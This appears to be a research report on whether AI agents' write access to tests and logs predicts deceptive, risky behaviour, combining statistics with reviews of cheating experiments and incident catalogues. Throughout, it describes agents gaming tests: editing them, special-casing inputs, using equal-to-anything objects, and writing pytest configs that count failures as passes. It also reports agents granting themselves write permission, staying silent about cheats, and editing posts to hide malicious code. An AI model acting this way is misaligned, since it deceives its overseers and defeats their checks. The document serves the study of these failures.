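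Once the flag is common, most of the information it provides comes from its absence, and the total is also smaller. Mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty on average, falls from 0.0168 bits per deployment at 20% prevalence to 0.0028 bits at 95%, about a sixth as much.

The odds ratio also becomes harder to estimate as the flag spreads, because an assessor needs to see some risky deployments without the flag. If 0.125% of unflagged deployments are risky, the assessor needs about 8,000 of them to find ten risky ones. That requires following 10,000 deployments in total when 20% carry the flag, 160,000 when 95% do, and 800,000 when 99% do.

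Statisticians disagree on how much weight the odds ratio deserves. *The diagnostic odds ratio* (2003) proposes it as a single indicator of test performance, because two tests are hard to rank when, for example, one has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, object that many pairs of sensitivity and false-positive rate produce the same odds ratio, so a single number can't describe how well a marker separates cases from non-cases.

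In invented data from Pepe and colleagues, a screening marker has an odds ratio of about 507 in both men and women. It finds 97% of cases among men and 94% among women, but it flags 6% of healthy men and 3% of healthy women. The positive likelihood ratio is therefore about 16 for men and 31 for women. Pepe and colleagues consider the marker better for screening women because a programme for the general population has to keep false alarms very low.

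The tamper flag is an even stronger example of their point. A flag can have an odds ratio of 37.6 whether it more than quadruples the estimated risk or raises it by only 5%. The odds ratio is useful for describing how closely risk and access are associated, but an assessor choosing which deployments to inspect needs the likelihood ratios.

### Strong risk factors that screen poorly

Medical researchers have studied this gap between association and screening for decades. Khoury, Newill and Chase (1985), in *Epidemiologic evaluation of screening for risk factors*, derived how a test's performance depends on the frequency of the risk factor, the frequency of the disease and the relative risk. For genetic markers, they found that even with very large relative risks, performance depends on how common the marker is compared with the disease. Wald, Hackshaw and Frost (1999), in *When can a risk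 factor be used as a worthwhile screening test?*, argue that a risk factor must be very strongly associated with a disorder to be worth screening for. They think too few people recognise this and that researchers propose many risk factors as tests unnecessarily.

Pepe and colleagues calculate how well a marker strongly associated with a disease separates cases from healthy people. Oestrogen replacement therapy without a second hormone has an odds ratio of about 3 for cancer of the womb lining, which epidemiologists regard as a strong association. A marker with that odds ratio that flags 10% of healthy people detects only about 25% of cases. To detect 80% of cases, it has to flag almost 60% of healthy people.

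Many familiar medical risk factors are weak in the first of these ways. According to *The efficacy of combining several risk factors as a screening test*, cholesterol or blood pressure alone detects only about 15% of later heart disease events at a 5% false-positive rate, a likelihood ratio of 3. Genetic scores, which add up many small genetic differences linked to a disease, do no better. Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues analysed 926 of them in *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, and the median score detected 11% of cases at the same false-positive rate. For coronary artery disease, a positive result raised a 50-year-old's ten-year odds from 1:19 to about 1:8.

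The saturated tamper flag has the opposite weakness, because it misses almost no risky deployments but flags almost every deployment. The problem is how common the flag is, since its association with risk in the invented example is far stronger than those medical associations. If an assessor could tighten the flag until only 5% of safe deployments carried it, and the odds ratio stayed at 37.6, it would catch about 66% of the risky ones.

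*Quantification of population benefit in evaluation of biomarkers* (Li, Blount and colleagues, 2014) isolates that effect by holding the odds ratio fixed while the marker becomes more common. With an odds ratio of 50, as the share of the population with the marker rises from 10% to 70%, sensitivity rises from 83.6% to 99.1% and specificity falls from 90.7% to 30.3%. The paper's figures give positive likelihood ratios of about 9.0 at 10% marker prevalence, 3.3 at 30% and 1.4 at 70%, each close to the ceiling for that prevalence.

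They also discuss a real marker of roughly this kind, a form of the gene GSTM1 that about 51% of people have. It is associated with bladder cancer, with an odds ratio of 1.9. As a test for the cancer, it would have a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 50%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Even if everyone with the cancer carried this form, carrying it would only about double a person's estimated risk, because about half the population are carriers.

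Pepe and colleagues accept that a marker too weak to classify individuals may still help to choose a group for prevention or closer screening. Someone with a limited budget can concentrate on people whose risk is three times that of everyone else. The marker also becomes less useful for this purpose as it spreads, because targeting 95% of deployments is hardly different from covering them all.

### When access spreads without adding risk

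The table depends on the assumption that agents become riskier when they gain access, which may be false. Task difficulty could explain the whole difference between flagged and unflagged deployments. If so, giving the remaining agents access would change what they can do but not how many of them deceive anyone.

Suppose, then, that access spreads to 95% of deployments and the same 100 are risky as before. Of the ten risky deployments that had no flag, nine gain it, as do 7,491 safe ones. The result looks much like the earlier one by the positive likelihood ratio and very different by the number of risky deployments:

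| At 95% prevalence | Access adds risk | Access adds no risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risky, with the flag | 427.5 | 99 |
| Risky, without the flag | 0.6 | 1 |
| Safe, with the flag | 9,072.5 | 9,401 |
| Safe, without the flag | 499.4 | 499 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.028 | 0.198 |
| Odds ratio | 37.6 | 5.3 |
| All risky deployments | 428 | 100 |

A ratio near 1 is thus compatible with a fourfold rise in risk and with no rise at all. This is because, when 95% of deployments carry the flag and few are risky, any flag associated with higher risk has a positive likelihood ratio between 1 and about 1.05. A value in that range reflects how common the flag is, so it does not show that tamper capacity is harmless.

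The negative likelihood ratio and the odds ratio differ between the two columns, but in practice they would seldom show whether access adds risk. Both depend on how many risky deployments the assessor finds among the 500 without the flag. The expected number is 0.6 if access adds risk and 1 if it doesn't, so the assessor would find none a little over half the time in the first case and 37% of the time in the second.

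Records from before the spread would better show whether write access adds risk. If it does, the share of flagged deployments that turn out risky stays at 4.5% while the share among all deployments climbs from 1% to 4.3%. If it adds none, the share among all deployments stays at 1% and the share among flagged ones drops to about 1%, because thousands of safe agents have joined the flagged group. Few assessors are likely to have records from when only a fifth of agents could tamper. Even those who do would have to allow for other changes over the same period, including newer models, harder tasks and better detection of deception. Testing the same agent on the same tasks with and without write access is a cleaner comparison.

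## What experiments show when write access is removed and when it is held fixed

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents the same tasks with and without write access to the tests for their code. Removing write access reduced cheating, but much more for some models than for others. In these experiments and several later ones, cheating rates also varied widely when access stayed the same, and the tamper flag does not reflect any of that variation.

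### Tasks with no honest pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent cheated on a test or found a legitimate solution that the designer didn't expect. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might require a function that recognises prime numbers, while an altered test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. They instructed agents to leave the tests alone and to stop if they found a flawed one. Because an agent can pass only by cheating, the pass rate is the cheating rate.

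Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test, and the conflicting version adds a test that requires a different result for the same input. The benchmark has 103 short tasks from LiveCodeBench, each asking for one function, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, each asking the agent to fix a bug in a real, multi-file software project. The researchers tested eight models: GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI; Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic; and Qwen3-Coder from Alibaba. Agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed.

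With tests they could read and edit, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. The agents used four methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They special-cased the tested input, so that the program recognised it and returned whatever the test required.
- They returned an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with.
- They stored a hidden count, so that the same call gave a different answer the second time.

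Only the first method needs write access to the tests. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder used it for more than 79% of their cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods for more than 14% of theirs.

### Writable, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks. By default, agents could read and change the tests. In the read-only condition, they could still read the tests, but the scoring process restored any they had changed. In the third condition, the agents couldn't see the tests at all.

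Hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero, but it removed read access as well as write access, and an agent that can't read a test can't tailor its program to it. Comparing writable tests with read-only ones is therefore a better way to measure how much write access contributes to cheating. Making tests read-only worked particularly well against models like Opus 4.1, which cheat mainly by editing tests. Agents also completed fewer ordinary, solvable tasks when the tests were hidden, and read-only access restored that performance.

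The size of that step can be estimated from each model's methods. Suppose read-only access blocks every cheat that edits a test, and the agent tries nothing else instead. For Opus 4.1, less than 21% of the cheats would remain:

50% × 0.21 = 10.5% at most

Each of the four cheating methods accounted for more than 14% of GPT-5's cheats, so test edits, one of the four, made up between 14% and 58%. Without those edits, its cheating rate would fall from 54% to between 23% and 46%.

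Two studies from November 2026 allow the same estimate for newer models. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, ran two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three Claude 5.5 models on the same benchmark with editable tests. The last column of the table is calculated, not measured:

| Model and tasks | Cheating rate with writable tests | Share of cheats that edited tests | Estimated rate without those cheats |
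|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 50% | over 79% | under 10.5% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 14–58% | 23–46% |
| o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 14–58% | 21–42% |
| Qwen3-235B, LiveCodeBench | 9.1% (18 of 197) | 72% (13 of 18) | 2.5% |
| Mistral Large 3, LiveCodeBench | 15.3% (31 of 203) | 10% (3 of 31) | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, LiveCodeBench | 21.7% (39 of 180) | 0% | 21.7% |

Write-protecting the tests would prevent most of Qwen3-235B's cheating, about a tenth of Mistral Large 3's and none of Sonnet 5.5's, because Sonnet special-cased the failing test every time. The older Claude models' preference for editing tests may have disappeared, or it may be specific to large software projects, since Ghosh used only single-function tasks.

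The estimates probably overstate the benefit of read-only access, because an agent that can't edit a test may cheat in another way. The conference submission of *ImpossibleBench* describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified two contradictory tests and reasoned that its instructions ruled out changing them, so it would have to adapt the program. It then added a counter so that the program returned a different answer on the second call, and it passed.

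### Cheating by agents that can't edit the tests

A deployment without the flag is safer than the same deployment with it, but it still isn't safe. In most of Zhong and colleagues' LiveCodeBench experiments, the model received the function and its tests in the prompt, had no shell or file tools, and replied with code. An assessor who checked tools and permissions would probably not have flagged this set-up. With a loosely worded prompt, GPT-5 still cheated on 92% of the conflicting tasks.

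Protecting the test files can also leave other parts of the checking process exposed. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied agents that submit a program along with any supporting files they choose. The evaluator then adds the tests and runs them with pytest, a common testing tool. Pytest automatically loads certain configuration files from the project folder, so an agent can write one that makes failing tests count as passes. The agent writes this file before the tests are added and never touches a test file.

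Such an agent has tamper capacity, but an assessor who checked only whether the test files were write-protected would record that it doesn't. A better question is whether the agent can write to any file that the testing software loads.

The flag also has the same value for read-only and hidden tests, since the agent can't change either. But hiding the tests makes a large difference for a model that mostly special-cases, because it can no longer see which inputs to special-case.

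### Different models with the same access

Zhong and colleagues gave all eight models the same access, but their cheating rates differed greatly. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Sonnet 3.7 70%, Opus 4.1 54%, Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. GPT-4.1 hardly cheated. On the conflicting tasks, it cheated in only 13 runs across two versions of the agent software, about 2% if each version covered all 349 tasks.

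*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested whether agents cheat when most tasks have an honest solution. Each agent was given a folder containing a LiveCodeBench problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them, all of which it could edit. The main comparison used three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

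In 435 runs on the 145 problems with clear specifications, the three agents modified the tests to their advantage only once. The agent in that run was Gemini, and its program also passed the original tests. Gemini also deleted the test script in 3.4% of its runs, apparently to tidy up after solving the problem. Gabor and colleagues don't count those deletions as cheating, but they would look like tampering to an assessor who monitored only file changes.

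Nine other problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the specification. Again, no agent edited the tests, but the agents often wrote the expected answers directly into their programs. Codex did this on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. On the clear problems, they did it 0.7%, 2.1% and 0% of the time, respectively. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the increase is large, and it came from a change in the tasks while access stayed the same.

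Newer models vary just as much. In Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Sonnet's rate is about 13 times Haiku's, though both come from the same company and generation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026), another recent model, Qwen3.5-27B, cheated in 42 of 103 runs on impossible tasks (41%). These studies used different agent software, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

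Hu and colleagues compared a wider range of models under uniform conditions. They trained a small model until it learned to bypass tests, then gave its passing programs to other agents as examples from a teammate, without telling them to copy the trick. After ten examples, GPT-5.5 used the bypass in 0.4% of its own programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.8%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 84.9%. A model can have a low rate because it lacks the skill to use the trick, but this is unlikely for GPT-5.5, which is a strong coder.

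In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but later results have not supported this well. Ghosh found that the mid-sized model cheated most among the Claude 5.5 models. Gabor and colleagues later added models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found no significant trend over time across all developers, though the cheating rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that their test problems stayed the same while the models improved, so cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

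### Instructions, a way to stop, and training

With the same access, a model can also behave very differently depending on its instructions. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks dropped from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop if a test was flawed, explain the flaw and not tailor its code to pass it. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The wording mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks, where a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

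On those harder tasks, letting agents stop reduced cheating more than stricter wording did. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by submitting a phrase that called for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option to stop helped most with the two models that used varied methods, while read-only access helped most with Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests. An assessor therefore can't tell from the flag alone which safeguard a deployment needs.

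Later work supports the effect of both measures. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a study by Gomez in which eight models cheated in 23.6% of runs at baseline. A simple instruction against cheating reduced the rate to 16.9%, and a workspace policy combined with a formal way to report problems reduced it to 5.3%. With the policy and reporting channel, six of the eight models stopped cheating.

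Ghosh tested four sentences, one at a time, on 60 one-off tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had cheated 22 times. The agent cheated 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the full record, and 6 times when told either that a person would review the work or just that the session was recorded. It cheated only once with the most effective sentence, which told it not to special-case tests and mentioned no observer. Its success on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Ghosh tried only one wording of each sentence, on a single benchmark with one kind of cheat.

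Training can have an equally large effect. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), reviewers found tampering with tests in 3.7% of a model's training runs and tampering with the surrounding evaluation software in 8.3%. The team then added a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour during training. Across three SWE-bench variants, the average rate of attempted cheating, which includes looking up published fixes as well as tampering, fell from 37.8% to 1.3%. The same monitor measured this rate, so part of the fall may come from the model learning to avoid what the monitor detects.

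### The UK institute's cyber test

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also shows that models with similar access behaved differently, here on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The agents worked in isolated virtual machines with open internet access, and AISI had the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

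A comparison of 17 actions with two exaggerates the difference, because one persistent agent can take many actions in a single run. The number of runs gives a fairer picture:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent runs, gives a probability of about 2% that a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance. These runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Some prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. If Mythos 5 received more of those prompts, that would explain part of the gap. These runs are therefore weaker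 evidence of a difference between models than the coding experiments, which gave every model the same tasks.

It does include a clear case of an agent altering evidence. In the most serious sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The edits required only an ordinary account on GitHub, which hosts the project. AISI found no attempt to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's systems. Its security team noticed the activity through general network monitoring.

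### From cheating to concealment

A cheating rate is only a proxy for the share of risky deployments, because an agent can cheat without hiding it. In another run from *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test despite its instructions and then reported in its final summary that it had updated the test.

Ghosh measured disclosure and found that it depended on whether anyone asked. The Claude 5.5 models produced 55 cheats in the first main study, counting runs with the notice about an AI reviewer. When asked afterwards for a final report, they named the special case all 55 times, though the request invited candour by asking for "anything they should know". Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text at all. Whether silence counts as hiding is a matter of judgement. Either way, a developer who saw only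 passing tests would be misled, but would have learned of the cheat by asking one question.

Bobadilla and colleagues required their agents to give a reason for every tool call. In 44 of the 49 cheating runs, the agent disclosed the cheat in at least one of its reasons. In three of the other five, the agent edited a test and described only what was wrong with the test. If assessors counted only the undisclosed cases as risky, the risky share of runs across both models would fall from 12% to about 1%.

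Experiments on logs are much rarer than experiments on tests. Ghosh ran Sonnet 5.5 on 40 impossible tasks with a transcript of its actions stored in a file it could edit. In half the runs, the prompt named the file and mentioned that a reviewer would read it. Sonnet never altered the transcript, which puts the true rate of tampering below about 9% with 95% confidence. But it cheated in only one of the 40 runs, so there was rarely any cheating to conceal.

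An agent can also change tests without leaving a trace in the finished work. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet disabled the impossible test, ran the rest and restored the test in its next step. It may have done this only to check whether its program passed the other tests. The edits appeared only in a log outside the agent's reach. Studies that compare files before and after a run would miss such cases.

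### From experiments to real deployments

Impossible tasks also give agents an unusually strong reason to cheat. Most real tasks have an honest solution, so Gabor and colleagues' one modified test in 435 runs is probably closer to everyday work, at least for test edits. Differences in difficulty between real tasks may also confound comparisons. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, possibly because taking a shortcut in a complicated project requires more understanding. But none of these versions could be solved honestly, so the result doesn't settle whether difficulty encourages cheating on tasks that an agent could solve.

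The flag's likelihood ratios depend on how many deployments carry it as well as on the effect of write access, so even an accurate estimate of that effect is not enough to calculate them. Suppose every deployment faces one impossible task and counts as risky if the agent cheats. With Qwen3-235B's rates from the first table, 9.1% with write access and 2.5% without it, the positive likelihood ratio is 2.5 at a flag prevalence of 20% but only 1.04 at 95%. With Mistral Large 3's rates, it is 1.10 at 20% and 1.01 at 95%. The negative likelihood ratio at 95% prevalence is 0.27 for Qwen and 0.89 for Mistral, so the flag's absence is fairly good evidence of safety for Qwen but almost no evidence for Mistral.

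Unlike researchers running an experiment, companies decide for their own reasons which agents get write access. Suppose a company gave write access only to agents running Qwen3-235B and withheld it from those running Mistral Large 3. At the same rates, agents would cheat in 9.1% of flagged deployments and 13.8% of unflagged ones. The positive likelihood ratio would be below 1, and an assessor would wrongly conclude that write access makes agents safer, although it raises both models' cheating rates.

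## Why incident records say little about the flag

Experiments rely on artificial tasks, whereas incident records describe what agents have done in real use. Two organisations publish catalogues of such incidents, and both include cases of agents hiding or falsifying evidence about ordinary work. Readers cannot tell from either catalogue whether the tamper flag picks out the agents that do this, because a likelihood ratio also depends on the deployments in which nothing went wrong, and the catalogues leave those out.

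### The two catalogues

The larger catalogue comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that named an AI system and used words suggesting deception or shock. The posts also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat, because the researchers wanted transcripts of what the AI did rather than just complaints about it. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

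| Stage | Number left |
|---|---:|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 for evidence of scheming | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 means a transcript or screenshot makes scheming more plausible than an ordinary mistake, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182. The project has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The total for the year so far is over 1,600, according to Eastern Eye (2026).

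METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much shorter list of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests, took 24 from public documents and received two from companies it doesn't name. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task (overreach) and what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions (deception). Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

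METR's list is not a representative sample of incidents. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and listed only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. It also included every incident that public documents described in enough detail. Of those 24 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's new models. A developer that published less would have fewer cases on the list, even if its models misbehaved as often.

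Single cases can still prove that a behaviour occurs and show what form it takes. In one incident described by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a Gemini agent edited an automation file to change its own permission on a code repository from read to write. An assessor who had checked its permissions the day before might have marked it as read-only. Assessors who infer an agent's access from the incident report will therefore flag more of the risky agents than assessors who checked beforehand, and will overestimate the flag's sensitivity.

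Other incidents required no write access. Over several months, the chatbot Grok described review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. Another AI invented the results of trading simulations it had never run.

The catalogue also includes agents that hid nothing, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues count misaligned behaviour as related to scheming even when it is open. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of e-mails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. This failure was serious but open, so it doesn't make the deployment risky. An assessor would have to sort all 698 cases again before using them to test the flag.

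### Cases without a denominator

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that estimating propensity would take a figure they don't have, the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. The tamper flag's likelihood ratio has the same gap. Imagine that an assessor works through the incidents and finds that 97% of the agents had tamper capacity. If the incidents are representative, sensitivity is 97%. The false-positive rate has to come from safe deployments, and when few deployments are risky it is nearly equal to the flag's prevalence. The result then depends on which prevalence the assessor assumes:

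| Flag prevalence among comparable deployments | Positive likelihood ratio | Odds ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 63.5% | 1.53 | 18.6 |
| 85.5% | 1.13 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 1.02 | 1.7 |
| 98% | 0.99 | 0.7 |

The first two rows use the low and high estimates for all agents, and the last two are closer to coding agents. Depending on the row, the same incidents could make tamper capacity look like a strong risk factor or a slight protection. The last two rows are probably the fairer comparison for the posts on X, since Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases, and nearly all of their agents have the flag.

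The US drug regulator, the FDA, has the same problem with reports of side effects. It warns that its database can't show how often a side effect occurs, because it doesn't receive a report of every case, publicity influences what people report, and a patient and a manufacturer may both report the same event. Catalogues of AI incidents also differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor built from news articles. Its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) counts all the cases in the London study as a single incident.

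Changes in incident counts over time are also hard to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, a 4.9-fold rise, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. The spread of write access can explain little of the rise in incidents. In the running example, where flagged deployments are 36 times as likely to be risky as unflagged ones, raising the share of deployments that are flagged from 80% to 95% increases the number of risky deployments by only 18%. Most of the rise in incidents must have other causes, such as more agents in use, more capable models or people being more willing to post about incidents.

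### Too few deployments without the flag

A survey of deployments would supply the missing denominator, but when most deployments carry the flag, it would include few unflagged ones for comparison. At 95% prevalence, a survey of 1,000 deployments would include 950 with the flag and 50 without it. Suppose 4.5% of the flagged deployments, or about 43, are risky and none of the unflagged ones are.

That clean result is weak evidence. If the true risk without the flag is u, the chance of finding no risky deployment among 50 is (1 − u)^50. The 95% upper limit is the value of u at which this chance falls to 5%:

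(1 − u)^50 = 0.05

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

This limit is higher than the 4.5% risk of the flagged group, so deployments without the flag could still be the riskier ones, even with a count of 43 to 0. If the flag were unrelated to risk, all 43 would still fall in the flagged group about one time in ten, because that group is so large.

The same formula gives the survey size needed for a lower limit. The last column shows the chance of getting the required clean result if the true risk without the flag is 0.125%, as in the running example.

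| Upper limit for the unflagged group | Unflagged deployments, none of them risky | Size of survey at 95% prevalence | Chance of finding none |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.5%, equal to the flagged group | 66 | 1,320 | 92% |
| 2.25%, half the flagged group's risk | 132 | 2,640 | 85% |
| 0.45%, a tenth of it | 665 | 13,300 | 44% |

At 99% prevalence, the surveys would have to be five times as large. Researchers would have to follow 66,500 deployments to show that unflagged deployments have less than a tenth of the risk of flagged ones. They would probably find at least one risky unflagged deployment, and would then have to follow even more.

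Small errors in recording access also greatly distort the comparison when one group is this small. If assessors wrongly record 2% of the flagged deployments as unflagged, 19 deployments join the group of 50. The expected number of risky deployments in that group rises from 0.06 to 0.92, and its apparent risk from 0.125% to 1.3%. The flagged group would then appear about 3.4 times as risky as the unflagged group, when the true ratio is 36. An error rate of 2% is optimistic for a survey in which companies describe their own agents' permissions, since many have never checked them.

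### Incidents that an agent can hide

Unlike most risk factors, tamper capacity can also affect whether anyone learns of the outcome. An agent that falsifies its report and deletes the log entry that contradicts it may make its deployment look safe.

The size of this error is easy to derive. Call the true risks with and without the flag r₁ and r₀, and the chances that someone detects a risky deployment in each group d₁ and d₀. If there are no false alarms, investigators see a risk of r₁ × d₁ in the flagged group and r₀ × d₀ in the other. Dividing the first by the second gives:

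observed risk ratio = (r₁ / r₀) × (d₁ / d₀)

The observed ratio of incident rates in flagged deployments to those in unflagged ones is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the detection rates. If investigators detect 40% of incidents in flagged deployments and 80% in unflagged ones, a true ratio of 36 appears as 18. A true ratio of 2 would appear as 1, and an investigator would conclude that tamper capacity makes no difference.

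Incident records can also overstate the ratio. Companies may watch a coding agent with broad permissions more closely than a small office assistant, and developers may be quicker to post about its incidents. If 80% of incidents were detected in flagged deployments and 40% in unflagged ones, a true ratio of 36 would appear as 72. Correcting the observed ratio requires measuring both detection rates.

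Poor detection distorts the two likelihood ratios by different amounts. In the running example at 20% prevalence, detection rates of 40% and 80% would lower the positive likelihood ratio only from 4.66 to 4.15 but raise the negative one from 0.124 to 0.227. An assessor would then underestimate how informative the flag's absence is, and absence is the more informative result once most deployments carry the flag.

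Medical researchers have long studied a related error called verification bias, which arises when doctors verify test results mainly for patients who tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients, 100 of whom have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find cancer in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

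The usual correction assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result. That implies about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected estimate is that the scan catches 57% of cancers.

Cronin and Vickers show that this correction becomes unreliable when few cases are found among patients with normal results. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. They also simulated a screening programme for 5,000 people in which a tenth had the confirming test. The true area under the curve was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86.

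A saturated tamper flag puts assessors in the same position. Suppose they inspect all 950 flagged deployments from the survey and 10 of the 50 unflagged ones. If none of the 10 is risky, the negative likelihood ratio is 0, and the absence of the flag looks like perfect evidence of safety. If one is risky, they must estimate that five of the 50 are, and the ratio rises to 2.2, so the absence of the flag looks like a sign of danger.

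The medical correction also assumes that the check is equally reliable whatever the scan shows, and the equivalent may not hold for agents. A biopsy meets this condition because a tumour can't alter the result, but a log is less reliable if the agent can edit it. Scaling up from inspected deployments accounts for the uninspected ones, but it doesn't correct false records in those that were inspected. This problem is closer to what *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes as differential verification, in which researchers confirm the disease with one method in some patients and another method in the rest. In its example, a study of lung scans, 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the standard examination of the blood vessels, and researchers judged the other 74 by a different criterion.

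How much agents hide is uncertain. No agent in METR's 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But a catalogue of incidents is likely to miss successful erasures. If investigators noticed only one in 20 of them and 20 had occurred, there would still be a 36% chance that nobody noticed any. METR doesn't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

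A test of the monitors themselves gives better evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who worked inside Anthropic and played a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That was in June, and models have improved since. Anthropic also reads its agents' reasoning. Where a single developer is the only check on an agent, detection probably depends much more on records the agent can change.

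### Different jobs, running times and scrutiny

Even if every incident were detected, a difference in incident counts between agents with and without the flag could come from the different work they do. A coding agent may take thousands of actions in a month, while an assistant that answers questions from a company handbook takes a few hundred and has far fewer failures to conceal.

In the following invented example, tamper capacity has no effect. Coding agents take 5,000 actions a year and hide evidence once in 100,000 actions. Office agents take 500 actions a year and hide evidence once in 200,000. Coding agents make up 80% of flagged deployments but only 10% of unflagged ones.

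| Comparison | With the flag | Without the flag | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incidents per 100 deployments a year | 4.05 | 0.73 | 5.6 |
| Incidents per 100,000 actions | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Coding agents only, per 100,000 actions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Office agents only, per 100,000 actions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

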